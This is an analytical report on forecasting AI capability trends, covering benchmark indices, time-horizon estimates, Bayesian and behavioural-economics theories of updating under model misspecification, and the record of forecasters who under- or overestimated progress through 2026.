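The ECI provides an indirect check on the S-curves. The record score rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a gain of 11.5 points, or about 8.5 if rescoring raised the later figure by as much as it raised Astra's. By Epoch AI's rough conversion from ECI to time horizon, the horizon grew three- to fivefold in those five months. That would be most or all of the growth the S-curves allow, in a period when the curves should have been flattening. The conversion may be out of date, but this gain and METR's November results together make a plateau in 2026 look unlikely, at least on tasks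 with checkable answers.

The forecast failed, but the argument behind it still holds. Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve, it grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off after the last technology matures. An exponential forecast therefore depends on new technologies continuing to arrive in time. They have over the past decade, but Ge and colleagues say forecasters can tell whether another is coming only from knowledge of the field, not from the curve.

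### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose far faster in 2026 than any of these curves. The benchmark consists of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September.

This barely showed in the ECI. Opus 5 scored 161.6, which was 2 points below the trend for reasoning models and not a record. Astra's original score of 166 was less than a point above the trend.

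Threshold effects explain part of the leap, but probably not all of it. Opus 5 is 6.6 ECI points ahead of Opus 4.6. On a benchmark with the same slope in the ECI formula as the original ARC-AGI (0.21), that gain would raise a score of 0.5% to only 2%. Reaching 30% would require a slope of about 0.67. The formula may be inaccurate for scores so close to zero, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models also improved at something specific that the ECI hardly measures.

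The testing software also affected the scores. Astra's 63% came from the foundation's standard setup, which tests every developer's model under the same conditions. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A forecaster who compared the 99.9% with Opus 5's 30% would have overstated the gain between the two models by 37 percentage points.

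The steady index also doesn't show differences between fields. Counting only mathematics benchmarks, Lee gives Astra a score of 170, the highest at the time. For software engineering, Lee gives it 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The 6-point difference between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. The ARC-AGI-3 result was therefore strong evidence of a sudden change in one kind of problem-solving, but weak evidence that general progress had changed pace.

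### Readings since October 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 may signal a new change. Epoch AI's trend predicted that the best score on its release date would be about 168, with a 90% interval reaching just under 174. If the trend still held, about one new record in twenty would be that high by chance. The change in scoring between editions could account for some of the gap between the model's score and the predicted one, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

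In its assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that capability on a benchmark index the company uses had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said this estimate might be too high because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and the index measures tasks that are easy to verify.

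Anthropic's public models show how sensitive such a ratio can be to the last model included. In Epoch AI's September data, their scores rose 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, they rose 16.4 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.3. Ending the series instead with Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, raises the rate to 22.4 and the ratio to 1.7. This sensitivity is why METR's data on unreleased models mattered so much.

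The evidence is less encouraging for work that is harder to check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These tests measure ability at one moment, though, and a model can fall short of a standard while improving quickly towards it. Naam complains that the length of tasks AI completes inside OpenAI is growing slowly. This bears more directly on the rate of improvement, but he relies on only a few months of data.

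Forecasters now face much the same choice as in late 2024. If Fable 5.2 was a lucky result, Epoch AI's trend implies a best score of about 184 at the end of 2027. If it was a one-time jump of 6 points, the forecast is 190. If the leading models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, the forecast is about 205. The last two forecasts will differ by 3 points after three months and by 6 or 7 after six, so until the spring of 2027 forecasters probably won't be able to tell from the public record which fits better.

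## How a fixed model hides evidence: theory and laboratory experiments

Until later scores settle such a question, forecasters have to decide how much each new result should change their minds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, they multiply their earlier odds by how many times more likely the result is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose a forecaster puts the odds at 95 to 5 in favour of steady growth over a slope break. The forecaster then sees three surprising results, each four times as likely after a break as under steady growth.

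odds of a break = 5/95 × 4 × 4 × 4 ≈ 3.4, a probability of about 77%

A second forecaster starts from the same odds but finds a reason to doubt each result, such as an unusual benchmark or a developer who trained for the test. This forecaster counts each result as favouring a break by only 1.3 to 1.

odds of a break = 5/95 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 0.12, a probability of about 10%

The first forecaster now thinks a break has probably happened. The second would need twelve such results to think so. With six new models a year, that would take two years instead of six months.

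However, results from the same set of tasks may share an error, so a low figure does not prove that someone is filtering. If the first result deserves its full weight, but the other two largely repeat it and deserve only 1.3 to 1, the correct figure is about 26%.

Both of these forecasters considered a break possible. A forecaster who gives it no chance has odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so Bayes' rule alone can never change that forecaster's mind. Economists call a model misspecified when it leaves out the truth in this way, and they have proposed several rules for when people give up such a model.

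### Ignoring data that seem irrelevant

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, assume that people record only the information their model treats as useful for a decision. Their main example is a patient who takes medicine for colds. He might recover quickly from 60% of his colds with or without the medicine, but be certain that without it he would recover quickly from only 30%. He is unsure how well the medicine works, so he keeps track of the colds he treats, correctly learns that he recovers quickly from 60% of them, and credits the medicine with the extra 30 percentage points. He doesn't count his untreated colds, which would reveal the mistake, because he is already certain how often he recovers quickly from them.

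In this theory, people abandon their model when the data they have noticed become overwhelmingly more likely under an alternative (infinitely more likely, in the mathematical limit). An improbable outcome is not enough, because any particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips is extremely improbable. But 1,000 heads in a row would be far more likely if the coin were biased. Since only the data they have noticed count, people discover a mistake only by accident, through data they collected for another purpose. If the patient had merely been unsure about his untreated colds, he would have counted those too and found his error.

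So an error survives because the person is certain, even if the error is large. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give examples in which large errors last longer than small ones, because someone who greatly underestimates a factor's importance rarely has a reason to measure it. They cite Indonesian seaweed farmers who ignored the size of the pods they planted, although they could have learned from their own harvests that size mattered.

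Someone forecasting AI capability who is certain that an index rises by 14 points a year could make the same kind of mistake. They need only an up-to-date estimate of the current level to make the next forecast, not a list of their past misses. But a slope break would show up in that list as a run of misses in the same direction. A forecaster who was unsure of the yearly rate would keep re-estimating it and would probably notice the change.

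The theory assumes that people can ignore anything that is irrelevant under their model. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, since anyone would notice a mushroom cloud. They think people more often miss patterns that build up over many observations, none of which is very surprising by itself. Similarly, AI forecasters would probably notice a famous new AI model, but could easily miss that their last six forecasts were all slightly too low.

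### Waiting for something nearly impossible

In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012), a person follows Bayes' rule as long as their current model assigned new information a probability above some low threshold. If the probability was below the threshold, the person goes back to a wider set of possible models, uses the new information to update how likely each one is, and adopts the most likely.

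Under this rule, the three surprising results can either have no effect or overturn the forecast, depending on whether they arrive separately or together. Suppose each result has a 20% chance under steady growth and an 80% chance after a break, and a forecaster fully committed to steady growth has a threshold of 1%. If the results arrive one at a time and the forecaster judges each separately, none falls below the threshold and the forecast stays the same. If all three arrive in one report, their joint probability under steady growth is 0.2³, or 0.8%, which triggers a review. If the forecaster's wider view of the models gives steady growth 95% and a break 5%, the review raises the probability of a break to 77%, and the forecaster switches to it completely.

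Making reviews easier to trigger does not guarantee that forecasters will change their minds. With a threshold of 5%, two results that arrived together would trigger a review because their joint probability is 4%, but steady growth would still be slightly more likely than not, at 54%.

Dropping a model like this breaks Bayes' rule, and in theory an opponent could exploit that by offering bets that each look fair but together guarantee the forecaster a loss. Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2010) shows that the losses stay small if such switches are rare, so a forecaster can occasionally discard a standing model that fails a test without losing much.

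### Waiting for a better rival

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies people who keep one model in use and compare it with a rival. They switch when

probability of all the data under the rival ÷ probability of all the data under the current model > α

The threshold α is greater than 1, and a higher value represents a more stubborn person. With a threshold of 20, the forecaster in the example would keep assuming steady growth after two surprising results, when the ratio is 16, and switch after the third, when it is 64. The same threshold applies to switching back, so the ratio would have to move from 64 to 1 in favour of a break to more than 20 to 1 against it, a change by a factor of over 1,280.

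This stubbornness limits false alarms. If the current model is exactly right, the chance that a given rival ever passes the threshold α is at most 1/α, or 5% for a threshold of 20. But a forecaster who tries eight rival curves could have a false alarm rate of up to 40%. Ba shows that if the number of rivals is unlimited, a forecaster may abandon even the true model, because one of the rivals will fit the past too closely by luck. Someone who considers many alternatives therefore needs a higher threshold and will take longer to detect a real change.

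People can also keep a wrong model over every rival, including the true one, if they start out fairly convinced of it and it leads them to make choices for which its predictions are correct. In Ba's example, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market, so they never experience anything that contradicts them, while extremely optimistic investors trade and gradually learn how the market really behaves. Similarly, an AI evaluator who expects slow progress might build only short tasks, on which all the leading AI models score close to 100%. Such scores are consistent with both slow and fast progress, so no rival forecast could explain them better.

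Errors persist even more easily when people consider only small changes to their model. A forecaster who fits one straight line to the whole record and considers only making it slightly steeper never compares it with a line that bends.

None of these theories explains where a good rival comes from. Sometimes events reveal a possibility that nobody had thought of, and people then have to revise their probabilities to include it. In experiments by Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann, participants generally left the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. Suppose a forecaster thinks steady growth is twice as likely as a slowdown. If they responded as the participants did, they would still think so after discovering that a sudden jump was possible.

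### The two-urn experiments

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested how well people detect a change when they know one may happen. Massey and Wu suspected that people pay too much attention to the latest signal and too little to how reliable it is. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had found something similar in simpler problems. If a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but people don't know which side, then 4 heads in 5 flips favour a bias towards heads by about 13 to 1, and 32 heads in 60 flips favour it by about 30 to 1. People find the 4 in 5 more convincing.

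In Massey and Wu's task, a computer draws balls from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. It always begins with the red urn. Before each draw it may switch to the blue urn, and it never switches back. Participants see each ball but not the urn, and they know two facts about the system:

- **Signal quality.** The urns might contain a 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10 mix of colours. With 60:40 urns, a blue ball favours a switch by only 1.5 to 1, while with 90:10 urns it does so by 9 to 1.
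- **Stability.** The chance of a switch before each draw was between 2% and 20%.

In the first study, forty people at the University of Chicago worked through 18 sequences of ten balls. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for more accurate estimates. Massey and Wu compared each change in their estimates with the change that Bayes' rule required.

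When a blue ball appeared, participants revised too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of signal quality and stability. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, a typical blue ball should have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by 12. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, they should have raised it by 6 points but raised it by 2. As the researchers had predicted, the shortfall in points was much larger in the first setting, but as a share of the correct revision it was somewhat smaller. The raw revisions therefore support the researchers' idea less strongly than the two later studies do.

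In the second study, 32 students judged sequences chosen so that the correct final answer was nearly the same in very different systems. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% chance that a switch has occurred if the urns are 60:40 and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw. If the urns are 80:20 and the chance is 15% per draw, a sequence with only two blue balls (red, red, blue, red, blue, red) also implies 41%. Participants' estimates tended to be too high when a striking sequence came from a noisy, stable system, and too low when an unremarkable one came from a clear, unstable system. Carelessness alone should have produced similar errors in both cases. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons went in the predicted direction.

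In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have begun to predict blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, they waited on average until the chance of a switch was 90%. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, they began when it was 11%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas participants in the first study had mostly reacted too little. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities stay too close to their previous number, while people who must choose a colour can make only large changes. If that is right, the same AI forecaster might seem to react too little when stating a probability and too much when answering yes or no.

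In this common pattern, called system neglect, people respond mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them. They therefore underreact most in unstable settings with clear signals and overreact most in stable settings with noisy ones. System neglect predicts where reactions will be strongest relative to the correct ones, but not whether people will react too much or too little overall.

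### How far people misjudge the system

*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern in 30 people who did a similar task in a brain scanner. The replication is not fully independent, since George Wu worked on both studies. Both teams also estimated which values of the two system settings would best explain the participants' answers.

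| What participants knew | True value | Value implied by answers, Massey and Wu's first study | Value implied by answers, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch per draw | 1% | not tested | 3.7% |
| | 2% | 3.4% | not tested |
| | 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| | 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| | 20% | 10% | not tested |
| How strongly a blue ball favours a switch | 1.5 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
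| | 3 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| | 9 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

Participants behaved as if the systems were much more alike than they were. They overestimated the chance of a switch when switches were rare and underestimated it when switches were frequent. Similarly, they overestimated the strength of weak signals and underestimated that of strong ones. Wang and colleagues also found no correlation between a person's errors about the chance of a switch and their errors about signal strength, so someone who judges noisy evidence well may still misjudge how often things change.

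These estimates give a rough idea of how much discounting to expect. The second of Massey and Wu's studies included balls that favoured a switch by 4 to 1, the same strength as each surprising result in the opening example, and participants treated them as favouring it by about 2.6 to 1. Three results discounted by that much would take the forecaster from 5% to 47%, which is well below the correct 77% but far above the 10% that comes from treating each result as 1.3 to 1. Misjudgement of the size seen in the laboratory would therefore delay recognition of a break. For a forecaster to dismiss nearly all the evidence, as the second one did, there would need to be some further cause, such as a strong commitment to the old model.

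Practice does not reliably correct system neglect. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, gave people experience in 12 environments. They improved significantly in some and hardly at all in others, depending on how random the environment was and how consistent the feedback was.

### Forecasting a series of numbers

The experiment in *Demand forecasting behavior*, by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, is closer to what AI forecasters do. Participants saw a series of past values and forecast the next ones. *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, by Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), describes two kinds of random shock that moved the series. Temporary shocks affected a single value, like measurement error in a benchmark score. Permanent shocks shifted all later values, like a level jump. The task had six versions, with temporary shocks of size 10 or 40 and permanent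 shocks of size 0, 10 or 40.

Participants reacted too strongly to their forecast errors in relatively stable series and too weakly in relatively unstable ones, as system neglect would predict. Their accuracy suffered more in the stable series, so in this task overreacting to noise did more harm than responding too slowly to real changes.

In a later online experiment, reported in *Remediating system neglect in judgmental demand forecasting*, Vinakota (2023) found a disconnect between how people adjusted their forecasts and how well they performed, which Kremer and colleagues had not found. It may therefore be risky to judge forecasters by how strongly they react to surprises without also checking their accuracy.

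### Judging evidence by its conclusion

System neglect makes people misjudge evidence whichever side it favours, whereas biased assimilation makes them more critical of evidence that contradicts their beliefs. In the best-known demonstration, a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty descriptions of two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and both said that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

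The finding that people judge the quality of evidence one-sidedly has held up better than the finding that the evidence hardens their views. Arthur Miller and colleagues found the same one-sided judgements in 1993, but the hardening appeared mainly in students' self-reports rather than in attitudes measured before and after. In three later survey experiments, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no evidence that people react to unwelcome information by moving further away from it. AI forecasters therefore seem more likely to judge surprising results harshly and update too slowly than to become more confident in the old trend.

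Being more suspicious of a surprising result than of an expected one can be justified. Suppose that one test in five is faulty and that a faulty test gives a surprising result half the time, whether or not a break has occurred. For the forecaster who starts at 95 to 5 against a break, a surprising result has a 35% chance of coming from a faulty test, compared with 14% for an expected result, so it makes sense to check the surprising one first. But the possibility of a fault reduces the weight of a surprising result only from 4 to 1 down to about 2.8 to 1, and three such results would still raise the probability of a break to 55%. Nearly four tests in five would have to be faulty for 1.3 to 1 to be the right weight.

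### When to discount a surprise

For a series like the one in Kremer and colleagues' experiment, statistical theory gives the exact share of each forecast error that should carry over into the next forecast. If the sizes of the shocks are standard deviations, then in the long run this share, K, satisfies

K² / (1 − K) = (size of permanent shocks ÷ size of temporary shocks)²

| Permanent shocks compared with temporary ones | Share of the error to carry over | Change to the next forecast after a 5-point surprise |
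|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 points |
| A quarter as large | 22% | 1.1 points |
| Equally large | 62% | 3.1 points |
| Four times as large | 94% | 4.7 points |

A forecaster is therefore right to ignore most of a 5-point surprise only if past surprises have mostly been noise rather than lasting changes. The formula covers only changes in level. If the trend's slope changes, a forecaster who corrects the level by a fixed share of each surprise will keep lagging behind the new trend.

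There are also good reasons to keep using a simple model. Hong, Stein and Yu point out that a more complex one takes more effort to use, and that simplicity can help when people have to estimate a model's parameters from data. A forecaster with five scores can estimate one growth rate fairly well, but not two growth rates and the date of the change.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that when a model leaves out the truth, some non-Bayesian ways of updating can outperform strict Bayesian updating. This result applies only to particular rules, so it does not justify discounting evidence in general. A forecaster would need a reason to think that their own rule is one of them.

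### From urns to AI progress

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers, none of them AI forecasters, and the agents in the theories are mathematical idealisations. Applying the results to AI forecasting means assuming that experts who work for months with charts and statistical software make the same mistakes as people who judge coloured balls within seconds.

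The urn task was also easier than AI forecasting in important ways. Participants knew how likely a change was, what it would look like and how reliable each signal was, and the switch could happen only once. Massey and Wu acknowledge that people outside the laboratory usually don't know these things. AI forecasters have to estimate the chance of a slope break from a short record, and they disagree about which scores are reliable.

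Even if system neglect carries over, it need not make forecasters miss changes. If slope breaks came once every five years and developers released six important models a year, the chance of a break before each release would be about 3%. That is near the low end of the range tested in the experiments, where people overestimated the chance of a change. System neglect would also predict overreaction to noisy signals, such as a single benchmark score. Underreaction becomes more likely if breaks are frequent and the evidence is clear, for instance when several developers' models beat the trend on many tests.

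Participants in the urn studies also knew from the start that a change was possible. A forecaster with a fixed model may never have considered one, so the theories of misspecified models describe such a forecaster better than the experiments do. The forecaster may also have a reputation or a business that depends on the old trend. Massey and Wu thought that such an interest might slow people's reactions, as with a shopkeeper facing online competitors, but they did not test this in their experiments.

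## The record of AI forecasters

People in laboratory studies react too little to some changes and too much to others, so only real forecasts can show which mistake AI forecasters tend to make. Most forecasts of AI test scores that researchers have checked since 2021 were too low, though a few prominent ones were too high. It is harder to establish why these forecasts were wrong than to show that they were.

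### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, each with a $5,000 prize pool. The entrants were professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. They forecast the scores for the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

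| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given ranges as well as single numbers, and the MATH and MMLU results were far outside what they thought likely. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range would have had a 40% chance of covering the MMLU result but very probably would not have covered the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without any such limit. AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

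But the size of the MATH miss depended heavily on timing. The record came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, Steinhardt would have found the forecast 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. A fairer measure is how early the score arrived. The forecasters expected AI to pass 50% by 2025, and it did so three years sooner. By the start of 2025, the best score was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

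Some forecasters corrected their mistake quickly. Steinhardt had found even the contest's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, but in July 2022, weeks after the surprise, he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). The combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly better than his.

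Hypermind's forecasters badly misjudged MMLU scores for a second time. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt estimated that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%. One reader wondered whether the median still included forecasts from the year before that had not been updated. If so, the crowd would have seemed slow to change its mind even if every active forecaster had adjusted correctly.

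### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about humanity's future could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the 38 questions that had known answers, out of 172. On AI, the two groups had assigned these probabilities to what actually happened:

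| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to the one in Christiano's losing bet. The superforecasters did much worse on these four questions, but across all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate.

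Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the quantities moved slowly. Forecasters experienced with such questions have learned to expect trends to continue, which makes their forecasts worse if a trend breaks.

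The tournament also allows a rough comparison of forecasts before and after Minerva's release, which came close to the deadline for the first round. In that round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024, and Minerva had already reached 50%. By the final round they had raised their forecast considerably, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating future progress. The 9.3% in the table shows that they still expected too little progress. The comparison cannot separate the effect of Minerva from that of the other participants' arguments.

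### The LEAP panel

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

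In late 2025, a forecasting panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

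But a reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. With four such models, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. The result was weaker evidence than it looked, though a later record was harder to explain by luck. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

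#### The time-horizon forecast

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, which already covered most of the increase that the experts had expected by the end of the year.

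The experts' median forecast implies a doubling time of about 216 days, because going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings and 255 days were left in the year. That is close to METR's old estimate of 207 days, although METR had reported in January that horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. The faster estimate was for the 50% horizon, and the experts forecast a different one, but the two would have to be growing at very different rates to explain the gap. A doubling time of four months would have implied a forecast of 6.4 hours. Benjamin Todd, a panelist who writes about AI, predicted 6 hours.

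The experts' longer-term answer implies an even slower rate. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. At the pace implied by their own forecast for 2026, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. To reach eight hours in 2030, it would have to double only about once every three years after 2026. Comparing medians can mislead, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, the two answers suggest that many of the experts expected progress to slow sharply when the most recent measurements showed it speeding up.

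#### Revenue and mathematics

Todd graded several other forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

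The largest misses were in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The LEAP experts were less sceptical, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. In September 2026, an OpenAI model produced an apparent solution to one of them. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, which could take years, but if it is correct, the survey's median date was decades too late.

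Todd's review relies on forecasts he selected himself. Only five were his own formal predictions, of which three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low. But the direction of the misses agrees with the Institute's findings and with a second self-assessment, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), which scores predictions made in mid-January. The time-horizon forecast looked too low by early March. By summer, the author also thought AI had disproved a prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but that case was less clear on closer inspection.

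### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast on the other side is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI learns to do the work of programmers in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. At the end of December 2025, the group published a new model with later dates. Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

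Todd, citing the group's later work, estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after 22 to 29 months. This error is small compared with those of many low forecasts, but it varied by subject. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

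The scenario showed the course of events the group thought most likely, but Kokotajlo's median date was already later than 2027 when it came out. Progress slower than the scenario therefore did not make the group's actual forecast wrong. If a forecaster thinks 2027 is the single most likely year but gives later years a combined chance of 60%, an arrival in 2029 is not very surprising.

The group has since changed its dates several times.

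| Update | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moves its dates later |
| April 2026 | Moves Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Makes its timelines slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | Expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development |

An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research staff, so the milestone in the last row is harder to reach than the one in the second.

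Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that programming agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. That period includes December, when they had moved their dates later, so they did this at about the time that progress was picking up. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. A large part of the revision therefore came from a changed view of how good an AI has to be, which he could not have got from a new measurement of the pace of progress.

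In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods that did not depend on time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. A much larger revision came in November, after METR assessed Anthropic and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the near-doubling in the company's pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of their 2027 scenario, less than a year after they had judged that events were behind it.

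Some technical forecasts from the last few years were good. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits certain forecasters with extending trend lines even when the results sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, though most of its political and cultural predictions failed. But readers remember the essay because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

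### Four explanations for a miss

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster assumed too low a rate, updated too slowly, filtered the evidence or had bad luck. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

The clearest evidence that forecasters assume too low a rate of growth is the LEAP time-horizon forecast, which implies a doubling time of seven months. The experts may have had a good reason for choosing that rate, such as doubts about METR's tests, but it did not come from the latest data. Todd admits to a related mistake, which was to treat a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%. The rise from 2% to 4% is closer in difficulty to a rise from 10% to 20%. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 0.1, the three gains require about 2, 7 and 8 points of capability respectively. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points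 will therefore expect too little progress on a benchmark where AI still scores badly.

Slow updating means moving in the right direction but not far enough, as the superforecasters did after Minerva. After the same surprise, one of Steinhardt's readers noticed that the date Metaculus users expected for an Olympiad gold medal had barely moved, and wondered whether too few people were updating their forecasts. A general test is whether revisions are predictable. Forecasters who expect to raise their forecast next month should raise it now, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they are updating too slowly. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later once and then earlier three times, which is too short a record to judge.

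Todd's case shows how hard it is to identify slow updating from a single miss. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. Epoch AI estimates the two rates at 6.4 and 14.2 index points a year, which puts the midpoint at 10.3. After 18 months, a forecast at that rate would be about 6 points too low if the fast trend continued and 6 points too high if the old one returned. Choosing the midpoint was defensible given how little the data could then show about the two trends, but it guaranteed a miss if either trend held. A forecast with separate probabilities for the two trends would have shown that he had noticed the change but was unsure whether it would last.

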